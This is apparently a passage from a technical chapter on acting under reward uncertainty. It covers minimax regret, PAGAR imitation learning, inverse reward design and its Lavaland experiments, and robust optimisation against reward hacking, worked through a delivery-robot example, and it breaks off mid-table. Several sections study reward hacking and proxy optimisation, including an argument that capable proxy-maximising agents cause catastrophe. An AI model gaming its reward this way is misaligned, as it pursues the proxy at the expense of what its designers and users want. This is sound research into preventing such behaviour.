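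Regret has a practical advantage when the data don't determine the zero point. Any amount that shaping adds to every policy's value is also added to V*(w), so it cancels. The zero reward also stops being a problem, because every policy has zero regret under it.

The same is true of any reward under which nothing the agent does makes a difference. If one consistent reward gave every plan −100, and no other reward gave any plan less, all plans would tie under maximin. Every plan has zero regret under such a reward, so minimax regret depends only on the rewards under which the choice matters. This may be partly why *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) recommends regret for agents trained across many environments. Goal misgeneralisation is when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, and the paper argues that maximising the worst expected value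 leaves agents susceptible to it.

Regret depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling a reward doubles every regret under it. The designer therefore still has to fix the scale, which the known step penalty does for the robot.

### Regret depends on the assumed range too

Plan P's largest regret occurs when u is at its lower bound, L. There P is worth 12 + L and Q is worth 8, so P's regret is −4 − L. R's largest regret stays at 16, so minimizing the largest regret favors P when L is above −20 and R when L is below −20. No data support either bound.

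The upper bound matters as well. If it is U, and U is not far below zero, R's largest regret is 6 + U. P has the smaller one when

−4 − L < 6 + U, or (L + U)/2 > −5.

So the robot takes P whenever the middle of the assumed range is above −5. The centroid rule, which plans for the average of the consistent rewards, gives almost the same answer here, with a threshold of −6. Minimax regret is therefore less cautious in this example than it looks, because it is nearly the same as assuming that the unseen terrain is average.

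This is worrying if the terrain could do serious damage. With a range of −50 to 10, P's largest regret is 46 and the robot takes R. With a range of −50 to 50, R's largest regret rises to 56 and the robot takes P. The robot switches even though the risk of losing 50 points hasn't changed, because the terrain could now be worth more and the rule treats a missed gain as being as bad as an equal loss. Regret is therefore a poor choice for a designer who mainly fears damage, unless the reward makes damage count for much more than a missed opportunity.

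Minimax regret makes refusals less likely. On the map where every route crosses the strip and staying put is the default, a robot using plain maximin stays put once the lower bound on u falls below −12. Under minimax regret, staying put has a largest regret of 22, because u could be as high as 10, which would make P worth 22. The robot therefore sets off unless the lower bound is below −34.

Decision theorists also object that an option nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose the robot's first new map also has a short cut over a second unfamiliar terrain, and the short cut could be worth anything from −30 to 20. Its largest regret is 52, so the robot won't take it. But the short cut might be worth 20 when P is worth only 2, so P's largest regret rises from 6 to 18. R's stays at 16, so the robot switches from P to R. Maximin doesn't have this problem, because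 a plan's lowest value doesn't depend on what else is available. Some people would accept the switch because regret is about missed opportunities and the short cut adds one. But the result then depends on which options the designer lists, including any she added without much thought.

### Computing regret and reducing it

Maximum regret is harder to compute than the lowest value, which a linear program can find. Computing maximum regret means maximising V*(w) − V_π(w) over w. V* is the maximum of many linear functions, so the difference is convex, and a search for its maximum can get stuck at a corner that is only a local maximum.

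In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier compare a candidate policy only with nondominated policies, which are those that are optimal under at least one reward that is still possible. On the robot's map, these are P, Q and R. For each nondominated policy, a linear programme finds the reward under which that policy beats the candidate by the most, and the largest of these margins is the candidate's maximum regret. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, they acknowledge that there are usually so many nondominated policies that much of this method's advantage disappears. They therefore use only some of these policies, and add or remove policies as they learn more about the reward.

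Regan and Boutilier learn more about the reward through bound queries, in which the user says whether a particular part of the reward is above or below some number. They choose queries by how much the answers could reduce regret. Suppose the robot asks its owner whether u is at least −5. If she says yes, P's largest regret falls from 6 to 1. If she says no, R becomes the best choice, with a largest regret of 2. Asking whether g is at least −4 would be less useful, because a yes would leave the largest regret at 6 and a no would reduce it only to 4. In their experiments, queries chosen this way led to near-optimal policies without a precise specification of the whole reward. This makes regret more useful for choosing questions than for choosing a final policy when nobody can be asked.

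### Minimax regret in imitation learning

*PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023) applies minimax regret to imitation learning with neural networks, because a single inferred reward, such as the one with the largest margin, may not match the task. It treats a task as something a policy either accomplishes or fails, such as reaching a target with at least 90% probability. A reward is aligned with the task if every policy that scores high enough under it succeeds and every policy that scores low enough fails.

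Instead of a single reward, they keep every reward under which the expert does well enough. In the simplest version, these are the rewards r for which

U_r(E) − max over π of U_r(π) ≥ δ,

where U_r(E) is the expert's average total reward and the designer chooses δ. They then look for the policy with the smallest maximum regret over this set.

Training alternates between three networks. The antagonist policy learns to do as well as possible under the current reward. The protagonist, the policy Zhou and Li want to use in the end, trains on the same reward and also learns from the antagonist's experience. The reward network then changes to increase the antagonist's lead over the protagonist, with a penalty if the expert no longer does well enough. This lead is an estimate of the protagonist's regret, and it is too low if the antagonist has not found the best policy.

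A small example shows how optimizing a single reward can fail. The task is to visit two states, each with a probability of at least 0.5, within five steps. Only the first action matters, and a policy succeeds if it chooses one of the two actions with a probability between 0.5 and about 0.70. Every candidate reward is a mixture of a bonus for the first state and a bonus for the second. The reward that explains the demonstrations best puts all its weight on the first state. The best policy under that reward always chooses the same action, so it reaches the second state less than a quarter of the time and fails. Minimax regret leads to a policy that mixes the two actions in the right proportions if the set of rewards is large enough to include some that explain the demonstrations less well. The best-fitting reward scores about 2.8 on Zhou and Li's measure of fit, and they show that the method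 succeeds for any δ below 1.1.

They also prove that the method is certain to succeed under some conditions. Suppose that, under every aligned reward in the set, any policy that scores within m points of the best one accomplishes the task. Suppose also that some policy has a regret below m under every reward in the set, aligned or not. The minimax regret policy has the smallest maximum regret, so its regret is also below m under every reward. It therefore scores within m points of the best policy under the aligned rewards and accomplishes the task. The theorem also requires the gap between the scores of successful and failing policies to be large compared with the spread of scores within each group.

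It is hard to find a set for which such a policy exists. The set can't be too large, because no policy can do well under both a reward and its exact opposite. If it is too small, it may not contain an aligned reward. When δ is as high as possible, only the best-fitting rewards remain. Zhou and Li prove that, under an equilibrium assumption, the method then gives the same policy as ordinary maximum-margin imitation. The right δ depends on m, which depends on a task the learner doesn't know, so the designer has to guess δ, much as she has to guess the range of u.

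Zhou and Li tested the method on maze tasks in which the agent sees only a small area in front of it. In one task, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a target, and in another it has to find an opening in a wall. With ten demonstrations, their method needed fewer samples to do well than the established methods GAIL, VAIL and IQ-Learn. With only one demonstration, it still needed far fewer samples than VAIL. The method also did better than the baselines when agents were given demonstrations from a maze with one wall and trained in mazes with two or three walls or four rooms. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it reached the same performance as GAIL and VAIL in half as many iterations.

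The results in new mazes are the most relevant here, because fitting the demonstrations is not enough in those mazes. The other results mainly show faster learning, which could have other causes. For example, the protagonist also learns from the antagonist's samples. None of the baselines uses a set of rewards, so the experiments do not show whether regret works better than maximin over the same set. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2024)* presents the same approach as a change of aim, from matching the demonstrations to accomplishing the task behind them.

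### The smallest worst loss for a stated use

Regret is the right measure of loss if someone wants a policy. People also use inferred rewards to predict what a person will do, or to estimate how strongly she prefers one thing to another. Lazzati and Metelli cover all of these with one rule. The designer states the possible answers x and a loss L(r, x), which measures how bad it would be to give answer x if the true reward were r. She then chooses

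the x that minimises max over r in the consistent set of L(r, x).

If x is a policy and L is its regret, this is minimax regret. If x is a number and L is the size of the error, the best x is halfway between the lowest and highest values that fit the data. Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest worst loss the uninformativeness of the data for that use. Uninformativeness can vary a lot between uses, as in the robot example.

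| Use | Values that fit | Best answer | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the value of Q | 4 to 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Predict the value of P | 2 to 22 | 12 | 10 |
| Predict how much better P is than Q | −6 to 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Choose a plan | | P | 6 |

The owner's two choices are thus fairly informative about the value of Q and almost useless for comparing it with P.

This adds to Skalse and colleagues' criterion, under which an ambiguity is harmless only if every consistent reward leads to the same answer. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with three actions and two consistent rewards. The actions earn 1, 0 and 0 under one reward and 1 − Δ, 1 and 0 under the other. The best action differs between the two, so the ambiguity fails Skalse and colleagues' test even if Δ is tiny. But always taking the first action loses at most Δ, which may be acceptable. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that an even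 mixture of the first two actions would be even better. This seems mistaken, because an even mixture loses 0.5 under the first reward. The best mixture takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + Δ). For Δ = 0.1, that probability is 10/11, and the worst loss drops from 0.1 to about 0.09.

### A reward that is certainly wrong

Sometimes the designer needs a reward rather than a policy or a number, perhaps because she doesn't yet know which decisions it will be used for. Lazzati and Metelli's rule then selects the Chebyshev centre of the consistent set, the reward whose greatest distance from any member of the set is smallest. That greatest distance is the set's radius. If she picked an arbitrary consistent reward instead, her worst possible error would be the set's diameter, the largest distance between two members, since her pick and the true reward could be that far apart.

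The Chebyshev centre may lie outside the consistent set. In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a driver who is late drives at 100 km/h where the limit is 50, and someone wants to predict her speed when she isn't late. Only two rewards fit. If she always drives fast, she will drive at 100, and if she speeds only when she is late, she will drive at 50. Choosing either reward risks an error of 50 km/h. The centre predicts 75 km/h, which is certainly wrong, but only by 25 km/h in either case.

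Whether 75 is a sensible answer depends on the loss. It is a good prediction if the loss grows steadily with the error, but a bad one for someone who has to know whether the driver will break the limit, because on that question it gives the same answer as the prediction of 100. Lazzati and Metelli also point out that a designer with two uses in mind may need two different rewards, since the best reward for one use can be poor for the other.

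The robot can cross either of the two hazards that always appeared together, or take a detour that loses 6 points. Under every consistent reward, one of the crossings beats the detour. But if the robot can't randomise, the detour has the smallest maximum regret, at 6 compared with 10 for either crossing. A planner given a single reward will choose the detour only if both hazards have weights below −6, which contradicts the owner's choices, so a tie-break rule that picks a reward from the consistent set can't produce this policy.

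How much the designer gains by choosing the centre depends on how she measures distance. Suppose distance is symmetric and going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. Take the two members r₁ and r₂ that are farthest apart, and let r_c be the centre. Then

diameter = d(r₁, r₂) ≤ d(r₁, r_c) + d(r_c, r₂) ≤ 2 × radius.

The centre can therefore at most halve the worst error of an arbitrary pick. For ordinary straight-line distance between rewards with n entries, a classical result called Jung's theorem also gives

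radius ≤ √(n / (2(n + 1))) × diameter,

which is always less than 71% of the diameter. The worst error therefore falls by between 29% and 50%. These figures compare the centre with the unluckiest arbitrary pick. The centroid, for instance, may already be close to the centre.

If the loss is the regret from planning with the wrong reward, the distance has neither property, and the gain from choosing cautiously can be unlimited. Even if the expert is optimal, planning with an arbitrary pick such as the zero reward can lose everything she earns. Any reward that makes her policy the only optimal one avoids this loss completely, which in her own environment amounts to copying her.

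### Rob-ReL

Lazzati and Metelli turn the rule into an algorithm, Rob-ReL, that estimates how much better one policy is than another under someone's reward. The algorithm accepts demonstrations from experts whose maximum shortfall is known, comparisons between single runs, and comparisons between policies. It searches the consistent set for the smallest possible difference in value, m, and the largest, M, then returns (M + m)/2, which is guaranteed to be off by at most (M − m)/2. Both searches are convex problems. The algorithm assigns a penalty weight to violations of each constraint and alternately adjusts the reward and the weights.

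With finite data, they prove that the error is at most ε above this guarantee with high probability. The number of samples needed grows with 1/ε² and, in the worst case, with the fifth power of the task's length. The proof assumes that some reward satisfies every constraint by some margin. No reward can do this if the designer claims that an expert is exactly optimal, because the best policy never earns less than the expert. To use the guarantee, she has to allow the expert to fall at least slightly short of optimal.

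In one experiment, a simulated person called Alice values balls, squares and triangles on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm receives only six pieces of feedback consistent with these values, and estimates how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The differences it found ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so it returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. The true difference was 0.39, so the actual error was 0.19. Choosing an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have led to an error of about 1.64.

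The improvement from 1.64 to 0.82 would have occurred with any feedback, because the midpoint of an interval is always half as far from each end as the ends are from each other. Lazzati and Metelli also gave the algorithm the exact policies and transition probabilities, so the experiment doesn't test how well it works with limited data. It does show how little six pieces of feedback can establish. The interval from −0.62 to 1.02 includes zero, so the algorithm could not even rule out that Alice preferred steering left.

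More feedback would narrow the interval, and so would a stronger assumption, such as that the demonstrator was nearly optimal and not just fairly good. Lazzati and Metelli warn that a stronger assumption lowers the guaranteed error but leads to a larger unknown error if the assumption is wrong. The robot's designer could cut plan P's largest regret from 6 to 1 by assuming that u is at least −5, even though nobody has visited the unseen terrain.

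## Inverse reward design: treating a written reward as evidence

So far, the robot's designer has learned about the reward from the owner's choices. Designers more often write a reward themselves, try it on a few maps, and adjust the numbers until the robot behaves well. Suppose the designer settles on 20 for the goal, −1 per step and −4 per grass cell. Her maps contain no other terrain, so the weight for the unseen kind stays at 0. A robot that takes these numbers literally values plan P at 12 on the new map and crosses terrain she never considered.

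*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat the written reward, or proxy reward, as evidence about the reward the designer meant. In the paper's motivating example, an engineer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and for preferring dirt to grass. The robot then encounters lava, which was not in any of her tests. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in those tests. A robot that knows where she tested it can work this out, so it has no reason to treat the missing penalty as evidence that crossing lava is acceptable.

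Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this inference to how people understand language. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all". The robot similarly considers which other rewards the designer could have written and how each would have worked in her tests.

### From the proxy to a posterior

The central assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that is good by her true reward. Write w̃ for the proxy weights and φ̃ for the average feature counts the robot would produce by planning with them in the training environment. If the true weights are w, the probability that she writes w̃ is

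P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

A higher β means a more reliable designer. Z(w) is the normalising constant: it adds up exp(β w·φ̃) over every proxy she could have written, each with its own φ̃, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Bayes' rule then combines this with a prior P(w), which represents what the robot believed before it received the proxy:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

The result is the posterior, a probability distribution over the rewards the designer may have meant. The formula depends on the proxy only through the behaviour it causes in training.

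Suppose the designer tested her reward on the two maps where the owner chose her routes. With a grass weight of −4, the robot makes the same choices as the owner, preferring 10 plain steps to 6 steps with two grass cells, and 6 steps with one grass cell to 12 plain steps. Any other weight between −6 and −2 would lead to the same routes.

If the robot assumes she could have written any grass weight from −10 to 10, then 20% of the possible proxies lead to these two routes, 20% to plain ground on both maps, and 60% to grass on both. If her true weight is g, the three pairs of routes have total values of 24 + g, 18 and 28 + 3g, respectively. The middle column of the table gives the probability that she would write a proxy leading to the observed pair, for β = 1 and a robot that always takes the best route. The last column comes from an approximation explained below.

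| True g | Inverse reward design | Maximum entropy approximation |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 12% | 12% |
| −6 | 50% | 50% |
| −4 | 84% | 86% |
| −2 | 25% | 49% |
| 0 | 0.6% | 1.8% |

If every g was equally likely beforehand, the posterior is proportional to the middle column, so it favours weights between −6 and −2. As β increases, the column's probabilities approach 100% inside this range and 0% outside it. For a perfectly reliable designer, the posterior would therefore be spread evenly over the consistent set.

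No route on either map crosses the unseen terrain, so its weight u affects neither the numerator nor Z. The posterior for u is therefore the same as the prior, and the 0 that the designer left in place has no effect on it. The only exception is when the prior links u and g, for instance because rough kinds of ground tend to be about equally bad. Learning about g then also changes what the robot believes about u.

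### The normalising constant

Without Z, the difficult part of the formula, only the numerator would remain. In the robot example, this is exp(24 + g), which increases with g. It would make a grass weight of 0 about 55 times as likely as −4, although the designer's proxy kept the robot off the grass on the first map. A higher g raises the value of the observed routes, but it raises the value of the grassier alternative even more. Z corrects for this by comparing the behaviour she asked for with the alternatives she could have chosen.

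Computing Z exactly is usually impossible because the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every possible proxy to find its feature counts. It would also need a separate Z for every candidate w. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore try two approximations.

The first one samples a limited number of proxies, plans with each, and adds up exp(β w·φ_i) over the resulting feature counts φ_i. They found that it helped to add the behaviour that is best under the candidate w itself. The robot example suggests why. If no sampled proxy leads to grass on both maps, the estimate of Z is far too low for a designer who likes grass, and a weight of 0 looks almost certain to produce the observed routes. Adding the candidate's own best routes prevents this mistake. (The printed formula adds w·φ_w for the candidate without an exponential, which is probably a slip.)

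The second approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over routes:

Z(w) ≈ (Σ exp(w·φ(route)))^β.

This gives the same posterior as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning would give from β demonstrations of the behaviour that the proxy causes in training. The more reliable the robot assumes the designer to be, the larger β is, which has the same effect as adding demonstrations.

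In the table, the approximation is close to the exact model except near g = −2, where it gives 49% instead of 25%. Three times as many proxies lead to grass on both maps as lead to the observed pair of routes, so the exact model gives that outcome three times the weight, but the approximation counts each pair once. The approximation also counts a pair that no proxy could produce, with grass on the first map and plain ground on the second. But the exact model depends on which proxies the designer might have written, and the robot has to guess those too. If she would never have considered a positive grass weight, the exact figure for g = −2 rises from 25% to 66%.

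### Planning for the worst sampled reward

The posterior still has to lead to a decision. Maximising the expected reward would waste most of the work, because it amounts to planning with the posterior mean, much like the centroid rule. With u spread evenly between −10 and 10, the robot would take plan P just as it would with the literal proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights w₁, …, w_N from the posterior and plan for the worst of them. They consider two versions. One finds the worst weights for the whole route:

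max over routes of [ min over i of w_i·φ(route) ].

The other finds the worst weights separately at each step:

max over routes of [ Σ over steps t of min over i of w_i·φ(s_t) ],

where φ(s_t) lists the features of the state at step t. The second version is more pessimistic because the worst reward can change from one step to the next.

A route that crosses both of the hazards whose weights add up to −10 loses exactly 10 points under every consistent reward, so the whole-route minimum is −10. With enough samples, the per-step minimum is close to −20, because it counts a penalty of nearly 10 at each hazard. The per-step planner would therefore take a detour of 15 extra steps, although crossing scores higher under every consistent reward. It behaves as if both hazards had weights of −10, which the owner's choices rule out.

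The per-step version is much easier to compute because it gives each state a single score, which an ordinary planner can use. The whole-route minimum doesn't split into scores for individual states, so it needs a more specialised method, such as linear programming.

Both versions depend on the sample containing bad enough rewards. On the robot's new map, plan R beats plan P only if u is below −6, which has a probability of 20% under the even prior. If we compare only these two plans, the probability that N independent draws all miss that region is 0.8^N, which is 11% for 10 draws and 1% for 20. If only 1% of the prior probability were on values of u bad enough to rule out P, the robot would need about 460 draws to reduce the chance of a miss to 1%.

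The number of draws therefore affects how cautious the robot is. The lowest of 10 draws of u is about −8.2 on average, and the lowest of 100 is about −9.8. With a bell-shaped prior, which has no lower limit, the worst draw keeps getting worse as the sample grows. It is about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean for 10 draws and 3.2 for 1,000. A designer who takes more draws to make her estimate more accurate would also make the robot more cautious.

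In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the per-step minimum "substantially more robust", and they suspect the sampling is the reason. Suppose a route crosses three unfamiliar kinds of terrain, and in each draw every kind independently has a 20% chance of being seriously bad. With 20 draws, the per-step planner has a 97% chance of finding a bad value for all three kinds, because each can come from a different draw. The whole-route planner needs a single draw in which all three are bad, and has only a 15% chance of getting one. The per-step rule's advantage may therefore come partly from poor sampling. If so, better sampling would reduce the advantage, but the rule would still double count linked hazards.

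Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried three reference points, because the worst case depends on what counts as zero reward. The first assigned zero reward to the starting state, and the second assigned it to the average feature counts from training. The third subtracted a measure of how much reward the environment offers in total. The training feature counts worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a route similar to a familiar one. The researchers expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

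### Lavaland

The experiments used Lavaland, a grid world with dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The baseline was a robot that took the proxy reward literally when planning, and the measure was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

In the simplest condition, the robot had a separate feature for each of the four cell types, and the proxy came from a training map without lava. This tested for negative side effects, meaning harm from something the designer left out. The second condition tested for reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly under the proxy by behaving in ways the designer did not want. Here the robot had two sensors with three features each, and the sensors always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava gave the same reading as grass on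 the first sensor and the same reading as the target on the second.

The reward-hacking condition has the same structure as the two linked hazards. Training reveals only the combined value of both sensors' target readings. Suppose a real target is worth 10 and grass −2. Lava then scores 10 if the second sensor's features carry all the weight, and −2 if the first sensor's do. Both rewards give identical results in training. A cautious planner therefore prefers a cell that both sensors identify as the target, which is worth 10 however the weight is divided between them.

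Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in both conditions. These results confirm the method's logic more than they test its usefulness. When lava has its own feature, the largest-penalty rule would also avoid it, as in Huang and colleagues' grid experiment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had also chosen the planner using these two feature sets before they ran the main experiment.

The other two conditions are harder because the robot has no feature for lava. It observes each cell only through 50 noisy measurements, drawn from a normal distribution specific to the cell's terrain type. The designer intends to score the target 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2, and forgets that lava exists. In one condition, she fits a linear reward to the raw measurements of 1,000 sampled cells. In the other, she trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and writes her reward in terms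 of those labels.

With raw measurements, the robot avoided lava about as well as it had with the simpler features, even though nobody told it that lava was a separate category. This works because three familiar terrains leave many combinations of the 50 measurements untested. Weights on those combinations barely affect behaviour in training, so the posterior leaves them uncertain. If lava differs from the familiar terrains in those combinations, its score varies widely between sampled rewards, and its worst score is low.

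All the methods did worse with the classifier. The literal robot was more likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target, because the classifier had to assign each cell to one of the familiar types. Inverse reward design did worse because the robot saw behaviour based on the labels but tried to explain it with a linear reward on the raw measurements.

A robot that never moved would have scored perfectly in all four conditions, because the experiment measured only contact with lava. The results show that the method avoids unfamiliar terrain, but not how often the robot reached its target or how much longer its routes became. The experiments also used simulated designers, so they don't test whether real people make the kind of errors the model assumes.

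### What the method takes for granted

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. It would drive around a pot of gold if it had never seen one. They expect the posterior to be more useful for deciding what to ask the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea.

The prior must also include a reward close to the true one. "Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of describing terrain by its colour, as amounts of red, green and blue. As an invented illustration, suppose dirt is (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), grass is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the target is (1, 1, 0), and the robot has correctly learned that they are worth 0.1, −0.2 and 1. Only one set of linear weights gives these scores: about 1.06 for red, −0.06 for green and −2.56 for blue. Lava with the colour (0.9, 0.1, 0) then scores 0.95, almost as much as the target.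 Because the three known scores determine all three weights, every reward in the posterior gives lava the same score, and the robot drives into the lava however cautiously it plans over the posterior.

In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) finds a similar problem in a robot that learns from a person's orders. If its model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot may keep taking worse actions than necessary, no matter how many orders it receives.

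The model also assumes that the designer's errors are unsystematic and that β is known. In the robot example, a designer whose true grass weight is −8 would write a proxy leading to the observed routes 12% of the time if β is 1, but only about once in 22,000 times if β is 5. If the robot assumes a β of 5 when hers is 1, it practically rules out the true weight. A consistent bias, such as always underrating damage to other people's property, would mislead the robot in the same way.

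The model can also discard information that the designer got right. Suppose she knows that the unfamiliar terrain is a swamp and deliberately gives it a weight of −50. If none of her test maps contains a swamp, the weight doesn't change the robot's behaviour in training, so the posterior is the same as if she had written 0 or 50. Ignoring untested weights is sensible when they are accidental, but here it discards what she knows about swamps. She can avoid this by adding a map with a swamp to her tests or by putting her knowledge into the prior.

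### One reward for each environment

Adding test maps makes the posterior more informative, but it also makes the reward harder to write. A change that fixes the robot's behaviour on one map may spoil it on another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment instead. Each needs to work only where she wrote it. The method then multiplies the evidence from all of them:

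P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, map 1) × … × P(w̃_N | w, map N).

This assumes that, given the true reward, her error on one map has nothing to do with her error on another.

On the delivery robot's first map, any grass weight below −2 leads to the right route, and on the second, any weight above −6 does. The designer could therefore write −3 for the first and 1 for the second. These numbers contradict each other if taken literally, and their average of −1 would send the robot over the grass on the first map. Treating them as evidence about behaviour again favours weights between −6 and −2.

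Ratner and colleagues tested the idea in two user studies. In one, 30 participants used sliders to tune the weights for five grid worlds, either separately or all at once. In the other, 60 participants tuned a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Across both studies, designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also found it easier.

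Some of this improvement could have come from the Bayesian inference alone. To check, Ratner and colleagues also applied it to the single rewards that participants had designed for all environments at once. This reduced the regret in the grid worlds, but designing a reward for each environment separately still did significantly better. Dividing the task therefore seems to help in its own right.

Follow-up studies with grid worlds showed when separate design helps. It had the clearest advantage over joint design when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With two or five kinds per environment, it did about as well as joint design. It saved the most time when there were five environments, and the saving was not significant with three, seven or nine. Participants needed less time in easy environments, where many rewards produced the desired route. But these environments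 also led to more regret later, because a map on which almost any reward works does little to narrow down the true one.

In all these studies, participants saw the route they were supposed to produce. Real designers often have to decide what good behaviour looks like, and dividing the task may not make that easier. Ratner and colleagues also plan with the posterior mean, so their robot has no special protection against unseen terrain. Their method improves safety mainly by reducing the work needed to include more kinds of terrain in training.

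### Larger systems

Lavaland is small enough for a robot to plan with many proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify this repeated planning as a bottleneck, and work on larger systems has mostly adapted the underlying idea. For example, *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) infers a distribution over language models' objectives from their behaviour instead of from a written reward.

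In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that literal obedience to a written reward becomes more dangerous as agents become more capable. They study agents that maximise a fixed score for outcomes. An untrained agent is useless but mostly harmless because it lacks the skill to bring about extreme outcomes, whereas a highly capable agent can find extreme outcomes that score well, and under their conditions these tend to be catastrophic. A proxy built from a k-bit message can contain at most k bits of information about what the designer wants, and they argue that a safe proxy would need impractically many bits.

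This argument can still apply when the agent plans for the worst sampled reward. If each route's outcome is certain, the lowest score that a fixed sample of rewards gives each outcome is also a fixed score. Pessimism could still help by making the agent prefer to leave things as they are. But in the settings Marklund and colleagues consider, even with the best score chosen without information, a capable agent does far worse than an untrained one, which rules out a default that is so easy to specify. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a designer can specify "leave things as they are" without knowing a lot about the world and her own preferences.

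*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) presents the large-scale method closest to inverse reward design. The method uses a set of rewards instead of a posterior. The designer supplies a proxy reward and a reference policy, such as the current way of doing the task. The set contains every reward whose correlation with the proxy is r, measured over the states and actions that the reference policy produces. The agent then looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance over this set.

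The worst case has a short formula. Scale the proxy and the true reward so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Any reward in the set is then

r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × z,

where z also has mean 0 and variance 1 but is uncorrelated with the proxy. Let p be the new policy's average proxy reward. Let χ² measure how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy, as the average squared difference between 1 and the ratio of the two policies' frequencies. The proxy accounts for p² of this departure. In the worst case, z penalises all the rest, and the new policy's value is

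r p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²).

The reference policy scores 0. With r = 0.4 and p = 1, a new policy scores 0.11 if χ² is 1.1 but −0.52 if χ² is 2. Two policies with equally good proxy rewards can therefore differ in safety, and the agent prefers the one with less unexplained change in behaviour. The formula also gives a lower bound on the true improvement over the reference policy, in these scaled units, if the true reward is in the set and the new policy stays within states and actions that the reference policy visits.

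Outside those states and actions, the correlation does not constrain the reward, which could be arbitrarily bad, so the agent should never enter unseen terrain. In inverse reward design, by contrast, the prior limits how bad such terrain can be. The correlation r plays a similar role to β, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r.

They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management, a tomato-watering grid world and a language model. Several of the proxies had realistic flaws. For example, the traffic proxy rewarded speed, while the true reward counted commuting time, and the pandemic proxy left out political costs, which mattered as much as infections. The new method had better worst-case rewards than ORPO, an earlier method that relies on a single proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy.

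Liu and colleagues also developed a version that assumes a linear reward with known features, partly to avoid excessive caution. It had the best worst-case performance when the assumed features were right. Its performance declined when the true reward used in evaluation included features that were missing in training, whereas the general version's barely changed. Assuming a linear reward therefore makes the agent less cautious but more vulnerable to the designer omitting relevant features.

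Liu and colleagues' figures are least informative about unfamiliar states. When a policy reached states or took actions that the reference policy never had, they excluded those runs from the worst-case average and reported separately how often this happened. They identify such cases with a network that estimates how the two policies' frequencies differ, and training this network for longer made the cases less common. The network detected none in the pandemic and glucose tests, possibly because it had not trained for long enough or could not recognise rare events.

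## Using probabilities to limit the pessimism

A posterior gives the probability of each possible reward. The planner in inverse reward design uses these probabilities only to draw a sample of rewards, then plans for the worst one in the sample. An agent can instead give a bad reward more influence the more likely it is. Maximin can't do this, so a 1% chance of very bad terrain was enough to keep the robot at home.

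### Planning with the average reward

The simplest method is to choose the policy with the highest average value over the posterior. As with the centroid rule, this amounts to planning with a single average reward, here the posterior mean. If the probabilities are right and the agent faces many separate decisions, no other rule gives a higher average reward.

But the posterior mean discards everything about the posterior except its centre. On the robot's new map, plan P is worth 12 + u, which averages 12 in each of these cases:

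- u is certainly 0;
- u is −10 or 10, with equal probability;
- u is 10 with a probability of 98% and −490 with a probability of 2%.

The robot takes P in all three cases, although in the last P is worth either 22 or −478. Choosing by the mean is correct here if both the points and the probabilities are reliable. If crossing the terrain really loses the owner 490 points, then by her own standards a 2% risk of that is worth taking for a likely gain of 10. But a designer who needs a posterior over rewards is usually unsure of the points, and may have guessed the probabilities.

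Taking the mean also discards information about how the weights vary together. Suppose every split of the ten points between the two linked hazards is equally likely. Crossing either hazard then has a mean score of −5, and so does tossing a coin to choose between them. But only the coin toss has an average loss of 5 under every split.

### Averaging over the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) keeps some of this information. The designer picks a fraction a between 0 and 1 and averages each policy's value over the worst fraction a of cases, meaning the rewards under which that policy does worst. With a = 1 this is the ordinary average, which gives posterior-mean planning. As a approaches 0, it approaches the policy's lowest value, which gives maximin.

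Suppose u is spread evenly between −10 and 10, and g is spread evenly and independently between −6 and −2. Plan P's value is then equally likely to fall anywhere from 2 to 22. The worst fraction a of these values runs from 2 to 2 + 20a and averages 2 + 10a. The same calculation gives an average of 4 + 2a for Q.

| Plan | Average over the worst fraction a | a = 0.1 | a = 0.4 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
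| P | 2 + 10a | 3 | 6 | 12 |
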